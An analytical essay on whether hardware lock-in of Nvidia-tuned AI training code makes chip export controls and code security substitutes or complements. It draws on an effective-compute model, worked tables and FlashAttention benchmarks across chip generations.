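# Nvidia-specific training code, chip export controls and the protection of AI codebases

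## The claim and the terms it depends on

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The software that runs this training, called the training codebase, ranges from a short file that defines the model down to kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Engineers tune the lower-level code closely to a particular Nvidia chip, because a job that uses its chips twice as efficiently needs half as many. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most capable of these chips to China. American laboratories must also guard against theft of their code.

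The claim under test connects chip export controls to the protection of AI codebases. If stolen code runs well only on the chips it was tuned for, a thief with few of those chips cannot do much with it. The thief's gain would then depend mainly on how many Nvidia chips it has stockpiled, smuggled, rented or bought under licence, so chip controls would limit the damage from code theft as well as the supply of hardware. A laboratory that believed this could worry less about protecting its tuned kernels and more about protecting ideas that help on any chip.

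Three premises carry the claim, and evidence could count against each of them:

1. Code tuned to one chip loses much of its value on another.
2. Porting, which means rewriting the code so that it runs correctly and fast on a different chip, is slow or costly.
3. Export controls limit how many matching chips a rival can use.

The claim depends on all three premises. If a rival can port the stolen code in two weeks, the initial loss of speed hardly matters. If it can rent plenty of matching chips abroad, it has no reason to port the code. Hardware lock-in combines the premises about tuning and porting. It means the loss of speed or function when code moves to a chip it wasn't tuned for, plus the effort of repairing that loss.

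### Where the parts of the claim come from

No published work appears to argue the whole claim, so it has to be pieced together. The closest source is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND on how developers could protect the techniques and know-how behind their models. The paper observes that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. It adds that an insight's value to a thief depends partly on how easily it moves between hardware architectures. Together these points come close to the claim. But the paper also warns that stolen insights can help a rival country with poor hardware offset its disadvantage in chips, which counts against the claim.

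The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023) had already linked lock-in to chip controls, arguing that when China loses Nvidia's chips, it also loses the software that has grown up around them. An analyst quoted there estimated that Nvidia's libraries save a newcomer from hiring 100 to 150 engineers. That estimate is off-the-cuff and concerns building new programs rather than porting stolen ones, but it gives a rough idea of the work that lock-in might impose. The policy half of the claim appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium and predicts that export controls would substantially limit what rogue actors can do.

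*Lock Down the Labs*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, takes the opposing view that the coming algorithmic breakthroughs will matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that protecting them is much more important than export controls on compute. The disagreement is partly about what is stolen. Aschenbrenner is concerned with portable insights, methods that help on any adequate chip, and lock-in does not protect those. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain per year. At that rate, a rival who steals a year's worth of portable progress has in effect tripled its chips, whatever their make. The claim can therefore be true only of chip-specific code, and its importance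 depends on how much of a codebase's value is in that code.

### What a training codebase contains, from the recipe down

The top layer of the training code contains the model definition and the recipe. The definition sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. The recipe covers the mix of data, the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the model's weights. Little of this depends on the chip. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a working example from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The team's own code contains no CUDA, the Nvidia platform in which programmers write most kernels for AI training. One launch command starts the same script on machines with Intel, Nvidia and AMD chips. On the Intel machine, the team trained a model of 2 billion parameters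 on 7.77 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read.

The example is limited because the model is small, and the team's attempt at 80 billion parameters broke down in numerical errors within about a dozen steps. Foreman attributes the errors to the 16-bit number format at that model width rather than to the chip. Portability also takes ongoing work. The team keeps its own version of an open training library for the Intel chips and had to merge changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. It ran a 50-step test after each merge to confirm that the results still matched bit for bit.

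A recipe can also depend on the chip's number formats. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses 8-bit floating-point numbers in its V3 and R1 models. Huawei's Ascend 910 has no native support for that format, according to Huawei engineers in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They used 8-bit integers instead and report comparable accuracy. That result is for running a finished model, which tolerates rounding better than training does.

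One layer down, the code divides the work among chips. It has to, since the model does not fit on one. By Foreman's count, a model with a billion parameters in 32-bit precision needs 16 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser data. At the same rate a model of 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB, which fills fourteen chips of 80 GB before any of them has stored an intermediate result. Engineers have several ways to split the load:

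- Data parallelism gives every chip a copy of the model and a different slice of the examples.
- Tensor parallelism cuts single matrices into pieces.
- Pipeline parallelism hands successive layers to different chips.
- Sequence parallelism splits long texts.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts, the experts, for each token, and it places those experts on different chips.

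The methods are common knowledge and work on any hardware, but the best settings depend on the hardware, especially memory per chip and link speed. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange results inside every layer, so Foreman advises keeping it within one server. Zuo and colleagues had more freedom because Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend chips with bandwidth that is less than 3% lower between servers than within one. To generate text with DeepSeek-R1, they could spread its experts over 320 processor dies, while DeepSeek used groups of 144 Nvidia chips. A thief with different machines would have to find new settings, though this is probably one of the easier things to redo.

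The next layer down is communication between chips. Chips have to add up or pass around partial results, and each vendor supplies a library for this, such as Nvidia's NCCL or Huawei's HCCL. The libraries have similar commands, so code that only calls them is easy to move to another vendor's chips, but routines that a laboratory has written itself to get more performance from particular links are not. Gornshtein's *XLA vs CUDA* reports the same pattern in a small engineering project that trains on both Nvidia chips and TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The project uses one model definition for both, but the kernels and communication differ.

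### Kernels, CUDA and chip generations

Kernels are the lowest layer and depend almost entirely on the chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia chip as a collection of streaming multiprocessors, blocks that each have their own arithmetic units, registers and small fast memory. Since 2017 each block has also had tensor cores, units built for matrix arithmetic. The first version multiplied 4-by-4 matrices and performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. A programmer writing a fast kernel decides which streaming multiprocessor gets each piece of a matrix, when that piece moves from the chip's large memory to the small one, and in what order the tensor cores process the pieces.

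These decisions become outdated when the hardware changes. A chip generation is a family of Nvidia chips with a common design: Hopper (H100, H800, H200 and H20), then Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200 and GB300), then Rubin. Hopper added a unit that moves data between the two memories while the chip does arithmetic. Blackwell's tensor cores added 4-bit number formats. A kernel built around either feature cannot run on older Nvidia chips that lack it. "Matching chips", in the premise about export controls, therefore means Nvidia chips of the right generation.

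Programmers reach all this through CUDA, which includes a way of writing kernels, a compiler, and large libraries of finished routines. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says nearly two decades of refinement have made CUDA a strategic moat, since companies that build skills and code on it find it easier to stay. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN. Zuo and colleagues describe CANN's driver, runtime and libraries as analogous to CUDA's, and say that adapters for PyTorch, the most common framework for AI code, make porting "almost friction-free".

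That is a vendor's description of its own product. If it were complete, the premise about porting would be false, but the rest of the paper suggests that more work was needed. To get the speeds it reports, the Huawei team wrote optimised routines for Ascend, devised a new way of spreading the experts, and changed the number format. So an adapter can get existing PyTorch code to run, but making it run fast took the kind of work the premise describes. Cambrian's *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* reports how a university team handled the same choice when it was offered free TPUs. The team judged that rewriting a complex codebase in a new framework would take months, so it kept its PyTorch code and ran it through a translation layer.

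Whether a delay of months protects a codebase depends on how long its insights stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. A port that takes four months destroys the value of a trick that everyone will know in three months, but only delays the use of one that stays secret for two years.

### Utilisation

The usual measure of how well code fits its chip is utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses. Suppose a run needs 10²⁴ operations and the developer has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and finishes in 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. At 20% utilisation, the same chips take 58 days, and finishing in 29 would take 2,000 chips. Halving utilisation slows the run as much as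 halving the number of chips, because training speed is the product of chip count, peak speed per chip and utilisation. Better code can therefore make up for fewer or slower chips, and vice versa.

Real utilisation figures are scarce. ZenML's *Scaling Frontier AI Models on Google Cloud TPU Infrastructure* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a talk or case study, reports 68% utilisation for Anthropic on TPUs. If this second-hand figure is roughly right, excellent utilisation depends on engineers tuning the code for whatever chips they have, which need not be Nvidia's.

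### Export controls and the ways round them

Governments control AI chips to limit what people can train with them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the target is advanced AI and the computing power it uses, and that semiconductors are only the means. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips. The effect of the controls changes with policy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recently proposed changes could shrink the resulting gap in chip performance from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries, and complains that practice has since become less clear. Even supporters of controls tend to expect delay rather than a permanent barrier. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finds that such tools can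 delay the technology's spread but may not contain it permanently.

A developer under controls can still come to use Nvidia chips by four access routes:

- **Stockpile.** It bought the chips before a rule covered them. DeepSeek's parent company had 10,000 A100s by 2020, according to the National Security Policy Center (2025).
- **Smuggling.** The Wire China names it, along with stockpiling made possible by slow updates to the rules, among the reasons why Chinese developers did well despite the controls of 2022.
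- **Rental abroad.** The developer uses chips in someone else's data centre without ever receiving them, also known as remote access. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes the controls as already extending to such services.
- **Licensed purchase.** The US government permits the sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) dates the reopening of this route for Nvidia's H200 to January 2026.

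The routes deliver different types of chip, and for running stolen code the type matters as much as the number. Stockpiled A100s are a poor match for Hopper kernels because they belong to the generation before Hopper. Licensed H200s are Hopper chips, so they are a good match. A foreign data centre may have newer hardware than either.

Some people also cite lock-in to argue for selling China more chips, the opposite of the policy the claim supports. CNAS reports their argument that customers who depend on CUDA put their money and engineering effort into the American ecosystem instead of Huawei's. If they are right, strict controls could weaken the lock-in that makes stolen Nvidia code hard to use, by giving Chinese engineers a reason to become good at porting.

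"Rival" here means mainly a developer under export controls, which in practice usually means a Chinese one. A competitor in California that stole a set of Hopper kernels could buy or rent Hopper chips and use the kernels immediately, so lock-in would not stop it. The distinction is not strict, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the means to use an insight may sell it to someone who can. The victim's hardware matters too. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia's, and that OpenAI has made deals with Broadcom and AMD. A laboratory that runs one model on three kinds of chip has already separated the portable parts of its code from the rest, so someone who steals that codebase has less porting to do.

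## Economic theory: what stolen code is worth with different chips

To work out what stolen code is worth to a rival, it helps to combine hardware and software in one measure, which researchers who study AI progress call effective compute. For a developer with several types of chip, it takes this form:

E = a × Σ (nᵢ × pᵢ × uᵢ)

For each chip type i, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip and u is the utilisation the developer achieves. Summing n × p × u over all types gives the arithmetic the whole fleet performs per second. The factor a is algorithmic efficiency, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) relates to the compute budget needed to reach a given level of performance. A developer with an a of 2 can match one with an a of 1 whose fleet performs twice as much arithmetic.

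Stolen chip-specific code raises u, and only on the matching chips. A stolen portable insight raises a, which multiplies everything in the sum.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied the two kinds of progress, a 300,000-fold growth in training compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same period, and considered what the product (7.5 million) means. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a gain in software efficiency applies at once to every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only as new chips arrive. Gains in *a* do apply to every chip, but tuned kernels help only some of them, so the formula has to keep the two separate.

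Neither algorithmic efficiency nor utilisation is easy to measure. Algorithmic efficiency is relative, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, because researchers always measure it against a chosen level of performance. Utilisation is measured against a peak that vendors define, as *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes, and that peak changes with the number format. So a method for training stably in 4-bit numbers would raise the usable peak on Blackwell chips but do nothing for Hopper, even though the method seems portable.

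### A worked example

All the figures in this example are assumptions and don't describe any real company's holdings. Speeds are in PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second). The rival's *a* starts at 1.

| Chip type | Number | Peak speed of one chip | Utilisation | Contribution to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20,000 | 1 | 35% | 7,000 |
| Blackwell | 5,000 | 2.25 | 30% | 3,375 |
| Ascend | 50,000 | 0.8 | 25% | 10,000 |
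| Total | | | | 20,375 |

If the rival steals Hopper code that lifts utilisation on those chips from 35% to 45%, it gains 2,000 PFLOP/s, or 9.8% of E. Blackwell code that lifts utilisation from 30% to 45% adds 1,687.5 PFLOP/s, or 8.3% of E. A portable insight that multiplies E by 1.5 adds 50%.

The Blackwell code multiplies a sixth of the fleet's output by 1.5, while the insight multiplies all of it by 1.5. In general, chip-specific code adds its relative improvement times the matching chips' share of E.

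An insight that reduces compute needs by a factor of 1.5 is also not unusual. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that compute needs halve every eight months. At that rate, the whole field gains a factor of 1.5 in a little under five months.

Now take away the Blackwell chips. E falls to 17,000, the Blackwell code adds nothing, and the insight still adds 50%.

The formula overstates the value of the stolen kernels for large training runs, because it adds up the chip types as if the rival could use them all together. A single large run normally uses one kind of chip. The Ascend chips form the largest cluster in this fleet, at 10,000 PFLOP/s. Stolen Hopper code raises the Hopper cluster only to 9,000 PFLOP/s, so the rival's largest possible run would be no larger than before. The code would still speed up experiments and smaller runs.

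The 50% figure is also too simple, since an insight may be worth more to a developer with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on important advances in language models. Most of the advances tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together, these gains came to less than a factor of ten, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the remaining progress depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, and capability stagnates once compute stops growing.

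In a milder version, suppose the insight's multiplier is 1.5 for the full fleet and grows with the tenth root of compute. Removing the Blackwell chips lowers it only slightly, to about 1.47, but shrinking the fleet to a tenth of its size lowers it to about 1.19, a substantial drop. Chip controls can therefore limit the damage from stolen portable insights as well, but only if they cut the rival's total compute, including its domestic chips, by a large factor.

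However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that scaling up may have led developers to methods that favour large scale. A developer short of chips would have reason to look for other methods.

### Excludable chips, copyable code

Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), chips are both. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and a chip running one developer's job cannot run another's at the same time. Even hackers who break into a cluster lose access once the owner notices them. But once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption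 algorithm.

A partly successful defence is worth less for code than for chips. If customs officers and investigators stop 80% of the 5,000 Blackwell chips on their way to the rival, it gets 1,000 chips and a fifth of the benefit. But the rival can get all of a laboratory's code from a single successful theft, even if the laboratory stops 80% of the attempts.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who makes repeated independent attempts and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 64%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a laboratory learns from the attempts it detects, but repeated attempts still make a theft more likely. Chip controls also keep working after a theft, unlike security around the stolen file.

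### When each defence can stand in for the other

People who say that export controls and code security "reinforce" each other could mean that each compensates when the other fails, or that each is of little use without the other. In economic terms, the two defences are substitutes if strengthening one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

Comparing the rival's effective compute with and without each leak shows which applies. The baseline is the rival's fleet without Blackwell chips or stolen code. "Chips leak" means the rival obtains the 5,000 Blackwell chips.

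| What the rival may steal | Neither leaks | Only code or insight leaks | Only chips leak | Both leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell code | 17,000 | 17,000 | 20,375 | 22,062.5 |
| Hopper code | 17,000 | 19,000 | 20,375 | 22,375 |
| 1.5 times insight | 17,000 | 25,500 | 20,375 | 30,562.5 |

Suppose that harm rises in proportion to E. Protecting the Blackwell code then prevents no increase in E while the chip controls hold, but prevents an increase of 1,687.5 PFLOP/s if they fail. Keeping the chips out prevents an increase of 3,375 PFLOP/s if the code is safe and 5,062.5 PFLOP/s if it isn't. Each defence prevents more harm when the other has failed, so the two are substitutes.

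Chip controls also reduce the value of protecting the insight, though less sharply. Protecting it prevents a gain of 8,500 with the controls in place and 10,187.5 without them.

This is because chips and efficient code are complements for the rival, meaning that each adds more when the rival has more of the other. (In the formula, the cross-derivative of E with respect to n and u for the same chip type is a × p, which is positive.) A defender who takes away one therefore also reduces the other's value to the rival, which leaves less value to protect.

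Hopper code is the exception in the table. Protecting it prevents a gain of 2,000 whether or not the rival gets the Blackwell chips, because the rival already owns the Hopper chips. Controls on a new generation of chips therefore don't reduce the value of stolen code written for the old one.

### When both defences are needed

Harm may not rise smoothly, though. CSIS argues that China does not need to match the United States in total computing power. It only needs to concentrate enough chips for at least one of its laboratories to match American capabilities. A threshold like this can reverse the result.

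Suppose the rival becomes dangerous at 20,000 PFLOP/s of effective compute. With no leak it has 17,000. The Blackwell chips alone would take it to 20,375 and the insight alone to 25,500, so either leak is enough. Keeping the chips out is therefore worthwhile only if the insight is also protected, and vice versa, which makes the two defences complements.

Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, seems to have something like this in mind. He calls new ideas "compute multipliers" and says that leaks of labs' intellectual property completely undermine American export controls. A multiplier of 1.5 does make up for the loss of a third of a rival's chips. But the leak completely undermines the controls only if there is a threshold and the stolen insight carries the rival past it. If harm is proportional to E, the leak makes the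 remaining chip controls more valuable.

The result depends on where the threshold lies. At 28,000, neither the chips nor the insight would be enough alone, so one working defence suffices and the two defences are substitutes again. At 23,000, the insight alone would be enough but the chips alone would not, so the outcome depends only on whether the insight is protected. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for a real developer, or whether there is one, so it seems unwise to base a security policy on a guess about it.

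Complete lock-in rules out the complementary case, in which both defences are necessary. Blackwell code adds nothing to a fleet without Blackwell chips, so stealing the code alone can never take the rival past a threshold. Either the chips alone are enough and the code makes no difference, or the rival needs both and blocking one will stop it. This is the best theoretical argument for a laboratory to worry less about its newest kernels, but it works only while the controls on the newest chips hold. It also doesn't extend to Hopper code. At a threshold of 18,500, stolen Hopper code and smuggled Blackwell chips would each be enough, so both defences would be necessary.

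Real defences sometimes fail, so it helps to redo the comparison with probabilities. Under complete lock-in, the rival must get past both the laboratory's security and the chip controls to gain from Blackwell code. If each fails half the time, independently of the other, the rival succeeds 25% of the time. If the laboratory then improves its security so that it fails only 10% of the time, the rival's chance of success falls by 20 percentage points, to 5%. If the chip controls had already been failing only 10% of the time, the same improvement would have cut the rival's chance by 4 points, from 5% to 1%.

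If either leak is enough by itself, the pattern reverses, and better code security is worth more when chip controls are stronger. The same improvement is worth 20 points when chip controls fail half the time and 36 points when they fail a tenth of the time.

*Defense in Depth* (2019) analyses layers that an attacker has to get through one after another. A defender can use fewer layers if each is harder to breach, and keep the same overall likelihood of a breach. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) applies a similar idea to policy. It predicts that rivals will get round any single point of control and recommends governing through layers. This advice is sound if a rival has to get past every layer to gain anything. That is the case for Blackwell kernels, because a thief needs both the code and the chips to use them. If the stolen code contains an insight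 that also works on other chips, a thief gains something by getting past either chip controls or codebase security alone.

### Porting

Complete lock-in is an idealisation, because engineers can port code. Two numbers describe the effect: the share of the original gain that the port recovers, r, and the delay before it works, D. If the code would have stayed valuable for a period L, and a perfect, instant port would have added G to effective compute, the average gain over that period is:

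r × G × (1 − D/L)

If D is longer than L, the gain is zero. Lock-in is complete if r is zero or the port arrives too late.

The rival without Blackwell chips in the earlier example could port the stolen Blackwell code to its Ascend chips. The code raised utilisation by half on Blackwell. A perfect port would do the same on Ascend, raising utilisation from 25% to 37.5% and adding 5,000 PFLOP/s. If the engineers recover half of that gain, or 2,500 PFLOP/s, after 6 months, and the code stays valuable for 18 months after the theft, the average gain over those 18 months is about 1,667 PFLOP/s. This is almost exactly what the original code would have added on 5,000 Blackwell chips.

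A mediocre port can therefore be worth as much as the original, because it runs on a much larger fleet. The figure may well be too high. Ascend engineers could already have found the same tricks, in which case r is close to zero, or the tricks might depend on hardware that Ascend lacks. Experimental measurements of gains and porting times matter more here than the choice of formula.

Porting also weakens the result about substitutes. Once the port is finished, the rival has 19,500 PFLOP/s without any Blackwell chips. If the threshold is 19,000 PFLOP/s, either the stolen code or the chips alone would be enough, so a laboratory that relied on chip controls to protect its kernels would also need security.

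### Scarcity and the motive to steal

Critics of export controls would object that the controls and code security are not independent defences, because a developer short of chips has more reason to want efficient code and so is more likely to steal it. The best-known form of this argument concerns invention. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that "Scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls led Chinese companies to create training methods that use computing power very efficiently. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan likewise describes Chinese laboratories resorting to algorithmic and engineering solutions, though he attributes this to weaker domestic chips and scarcer capital as well as the controls.

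The economist John Hicks argued more generally that when one input becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. The evidence for his hypothesis is mixed. *Economic Conditions for Innovation* (2020) reviews research in which higher energy prices changed the direction of innovation for several products but not its overall rate, and other research that found a strong positive effect. Theft is another way to use less of an expensive input, so the same reasoning should apply to it, at least roughly.

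Whether chip scarcity raises the reward for stealing code depends on what the rival is trying to achieve. Suppose it wants to train a model of a fixed standard and needs 30,000 chips at $30,000 each. A stolen insight that makes training 1.5 times as efficient would reduce that to 20,000 chips and save $300 million. If export controls double the price of chips on the smuggling market, the same insight saves $600 million, so scarcity doubles the reward for theft in this case.

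A rival may instead try to get the most capability it can from the chips it has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, and in its basic version an algorithmic improvement adds the same amount of capability at any compute budget. If the rival values each unit of capability equally, losing chips doesn't change its motive to steal code, but if algorithmic insights are worth more at large scale, losing chips weakens that motive.

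A shortage of chips can also slow research. Heim observes that a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and so finds fewer insights of its own. Its gap in a then widens along with its gap in hardware, so it has more to gain by stealing.

The evidence is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes three ways Chinese efforts aim to overcome the compute deficit: getting more chips, industrial espionage, and adversarial distillation, or training a model on answers taken from an American model without permission. Distillation saves compute because American data centres generate the training data. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. But a developer with plenty of chips would also want a rival's answers and code, and nobody can observe how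 much these companies would have taken without export controls.

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, calls the incentives mixed. China blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. Lohn explains that Beijing promotes domestic suppliers even when this causes shortages in the near term. Some of the scarcity is therefore China's own choice and would persist if the United States lifted its controls. He also gives motives for theft that have little to do with chips, such as finding out what an unreleased American model can do in cyberattacks.

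The formula does predict which code a developer short of chips should want. A developer that loses the Blackwell chips has much less reason to steal Blackwell kernels, unless it expects to port them, but it still wants portable insights and code for its remaining Hopper and Ascend chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international agreement to restrict advanced chips, concedes that such a regime would encourage smuggling, home-grown chips and algorithms that need less compute. A government that tightens chip controls should therefore expect more attempts to steal the portable part of the codebase.

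## Experiments: tuned code on its own chip, on other chips and after porting

Researchers have often measured how fast kernels run, but hardly ever how long porting them takes. The best record of the gains from tuning is FlashAttention, a series of kernels that engineers have rewritten for successive generations of Nvidia chips, publishing each version.

### One kernel on three generations of Nvidia chips

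Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each token in a text to the others. For every token, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies all the queries by all the keys to get a table of scores. It then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, a step called softmax that needs an exponential for every entry, and uses the weights to average the values. With Q, K and V as the matrices of queries, keys and values, and d as the length of one query or key, the output is:

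O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention computes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times the work. Older code wrote the whole table to the chip's large, slow memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in tiles small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and never stores the whole table. This made attention two to three times as fast as the standard PyTorch version without changing the result, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods.

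The best way to handle the tiles depends on the chip. FlashAttention-2 uses the tensor-core instructions of the Ampere generation (A100). It also runs on the newer H100, but Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, found that it reached only 35% utilisation there, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. They rewrote the kernel around three features of Hopper:

- WGMMA, a matrix instruction that lets the tensor cores work in the background while other units carry on.
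- The Tensor Memory Accelerator, the unit that moves data between memories during arithmetic.
- setmaxnreg, an instruction that moves registers from the threads that fetch data to the threads that calculate.

Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues then had to rewrite FlashAttention again for Blackwell (*FlashAttention-4*, 2026). The table gives the best utilisation for each combination in 16-bit arithmetic.

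| Kernel | Target generation | Chip in the test | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | Ampere | H100 (Hopper) | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | Hopper | H100 (Hopper) | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | Hopper | B200 (Blackwell) | Does not run |
| FlashAttention-4 | Blackwell | B200 (Blackwell) | 71% |

The Ampere kernel still runs on a B200, where Zadouri and colleagues used it as a baseline. The Hopper kernel doesn't run there because Blackwell chips do not support WGMMA, so it is tied to a chip generation as well as to Nvidia. Blackwell's matrix instruction, tcgen05.mma, writes its results to a new 256 KB memory beside the tensor cores instead of to registers.

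Replacing the instruction would get the kernel running again but probably leave it slow, since Blackwell also changed the relative speeds of the chip's parts. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each of length 128, Zadouri and colleagues count 4 × 128³ operations, or about 8.4 million, in the two matrix multiplications. A streaming multiprocessor performs 4,096 of these per clock cycle on Hopper and 8,192 on Blackwell, so the multiplications take 2,048 and 1,024 cycles respectively. The softmax step needs 128 × 128 exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles on both the H100 and the B200 because each multiprocessor computes 16 per cycle. On Hopper, the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications and can run at the same time. On the B200 they take just as long, so any gap in the overlap leaves the tensor cores idle.

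FlashAttention-4 gets round this by computing some of the exponentials with a polynomial, on general arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle. It also skips most of the rescaling that softmax normally needs as new tiles come in. The bottleneck in the backward pass, the half of a training step that works out how to correct the model's weights, is the fast memory, so the kernel makes pairs of thread blocks share data. In the forward pass, it ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as the tested version of cuDNN, Nvidia's own kernel library.

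Tuned code can even be tied to particular chips within one generation. The B300 and GB300 are Blackwell chips, but they compute exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so the best settings are unlikely to be the same for both. *MpFA* (2026), which presents low-precision attention kernels, notes that code for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell cards cannot fully exploit the data-centre version.

A thief who cannot run a stolen Blackwell kernel can still read it and learn some ideas that work on other chips. FlashAttention-4 includes a scheduling rule that starts the longest pieces of work first. Zadouri and colleagues found that the same rule made attention 4–8% faster on an H200, and 7–14% faster for a common variant. Shah and colleagues say that their algorithm, as distinct from their code, suits any chip with good enough support for background execution and low-precision numbers.

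### What a private kernel adds to the public ones

FlashAttention's code is open, so nobody needs to steal it. A laboratory whose private kernels are stolen can lose only their advantage over the best public ones, and for ordinary attention that advantage may be small. Nvidia has since built many of FlashAttention-4's techniques into cuDNN, which now offers similar speed, according to a companion post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases on a B200. For causal attention, in which each token sees only the tokens before it, their backward pass was 8.0% faster and their forward pass 1.5% slower.

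Specialists at Meta and Colfax Research, a company focused on such work, produced these results. *AVO* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for better kernels, describes improving on FlashAttention-4 as requiring deep hardware expertise and repeated debugging and profiling. A private team could have found more improvements than the public teams did, but only the last 30% of the chip's peak performance was left to gain.

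Larger margins are more likely in low-precision training, where the peak speed is higher. Blackwell's tensor cores multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but each block of numbers needs a shared scale factor, and the blocks must run along the direction of the multiplication. Each of the six matrices in attention training is used in two products with different directions, so the usual method prepares two low-precision copies of each. *FLAMIA* (2026) avoids the second copy by giving 32 consecutive tokens one scale factor. If a laboratory developed such a method privately, it would be worth stealing, but an Ascend 910 could not use it in that form because the chip has no native 8-bit floating point.

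A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of the work. If attention takes 20% of each training step and stolen code makes it twice as fast, the step takes 90% as long, so the cluster does about 11% more training in the same time. The utilisation term of the effective-compute formula should therefore rise by about 11% rather than double.

### A working system moved from CUDA to Ascend

Moving code to another maker's chip can break much more than the kernels. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two jobs from the CUDA ecosystem to a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both jobs only ran models that had already been trained. In the first, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash of about 300 GB graded the answers of twenty other language models, for tens of thousands of prompts each. The second used a model of about 540 GB that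 answers questions about images. Yu ran both models with vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, and the plugin that adapts it to Ascend.

The jobs needed twelve patches to the plugin's source code before they would start and give correct answers. Several of the bugs had gone unnoticed because the standard text-only set-up never splits a model's layers between groups of chips, as the 540 GB model required. In one case, the plugin took the several parallel streams of data that the model carries from layer to layer, merged them into one on each group of chips, and then copied the result back out. This raised no error, so the model kept running and produced corrupted output.

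Other problems had no real fix, only workarounds:

- Yu turned off two features that speed up work across several chips, because they clashed with the way the second model takes in images.
- The image model ran without graph capture, which records a sequence of kernels and launches them together. The grading job used it despite the engine's warning that the feature was experimental and could hang.
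- Under sustained load, the chips stopped with memory-address faults inside compiled operators, which Yu could not debug from outside. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed.

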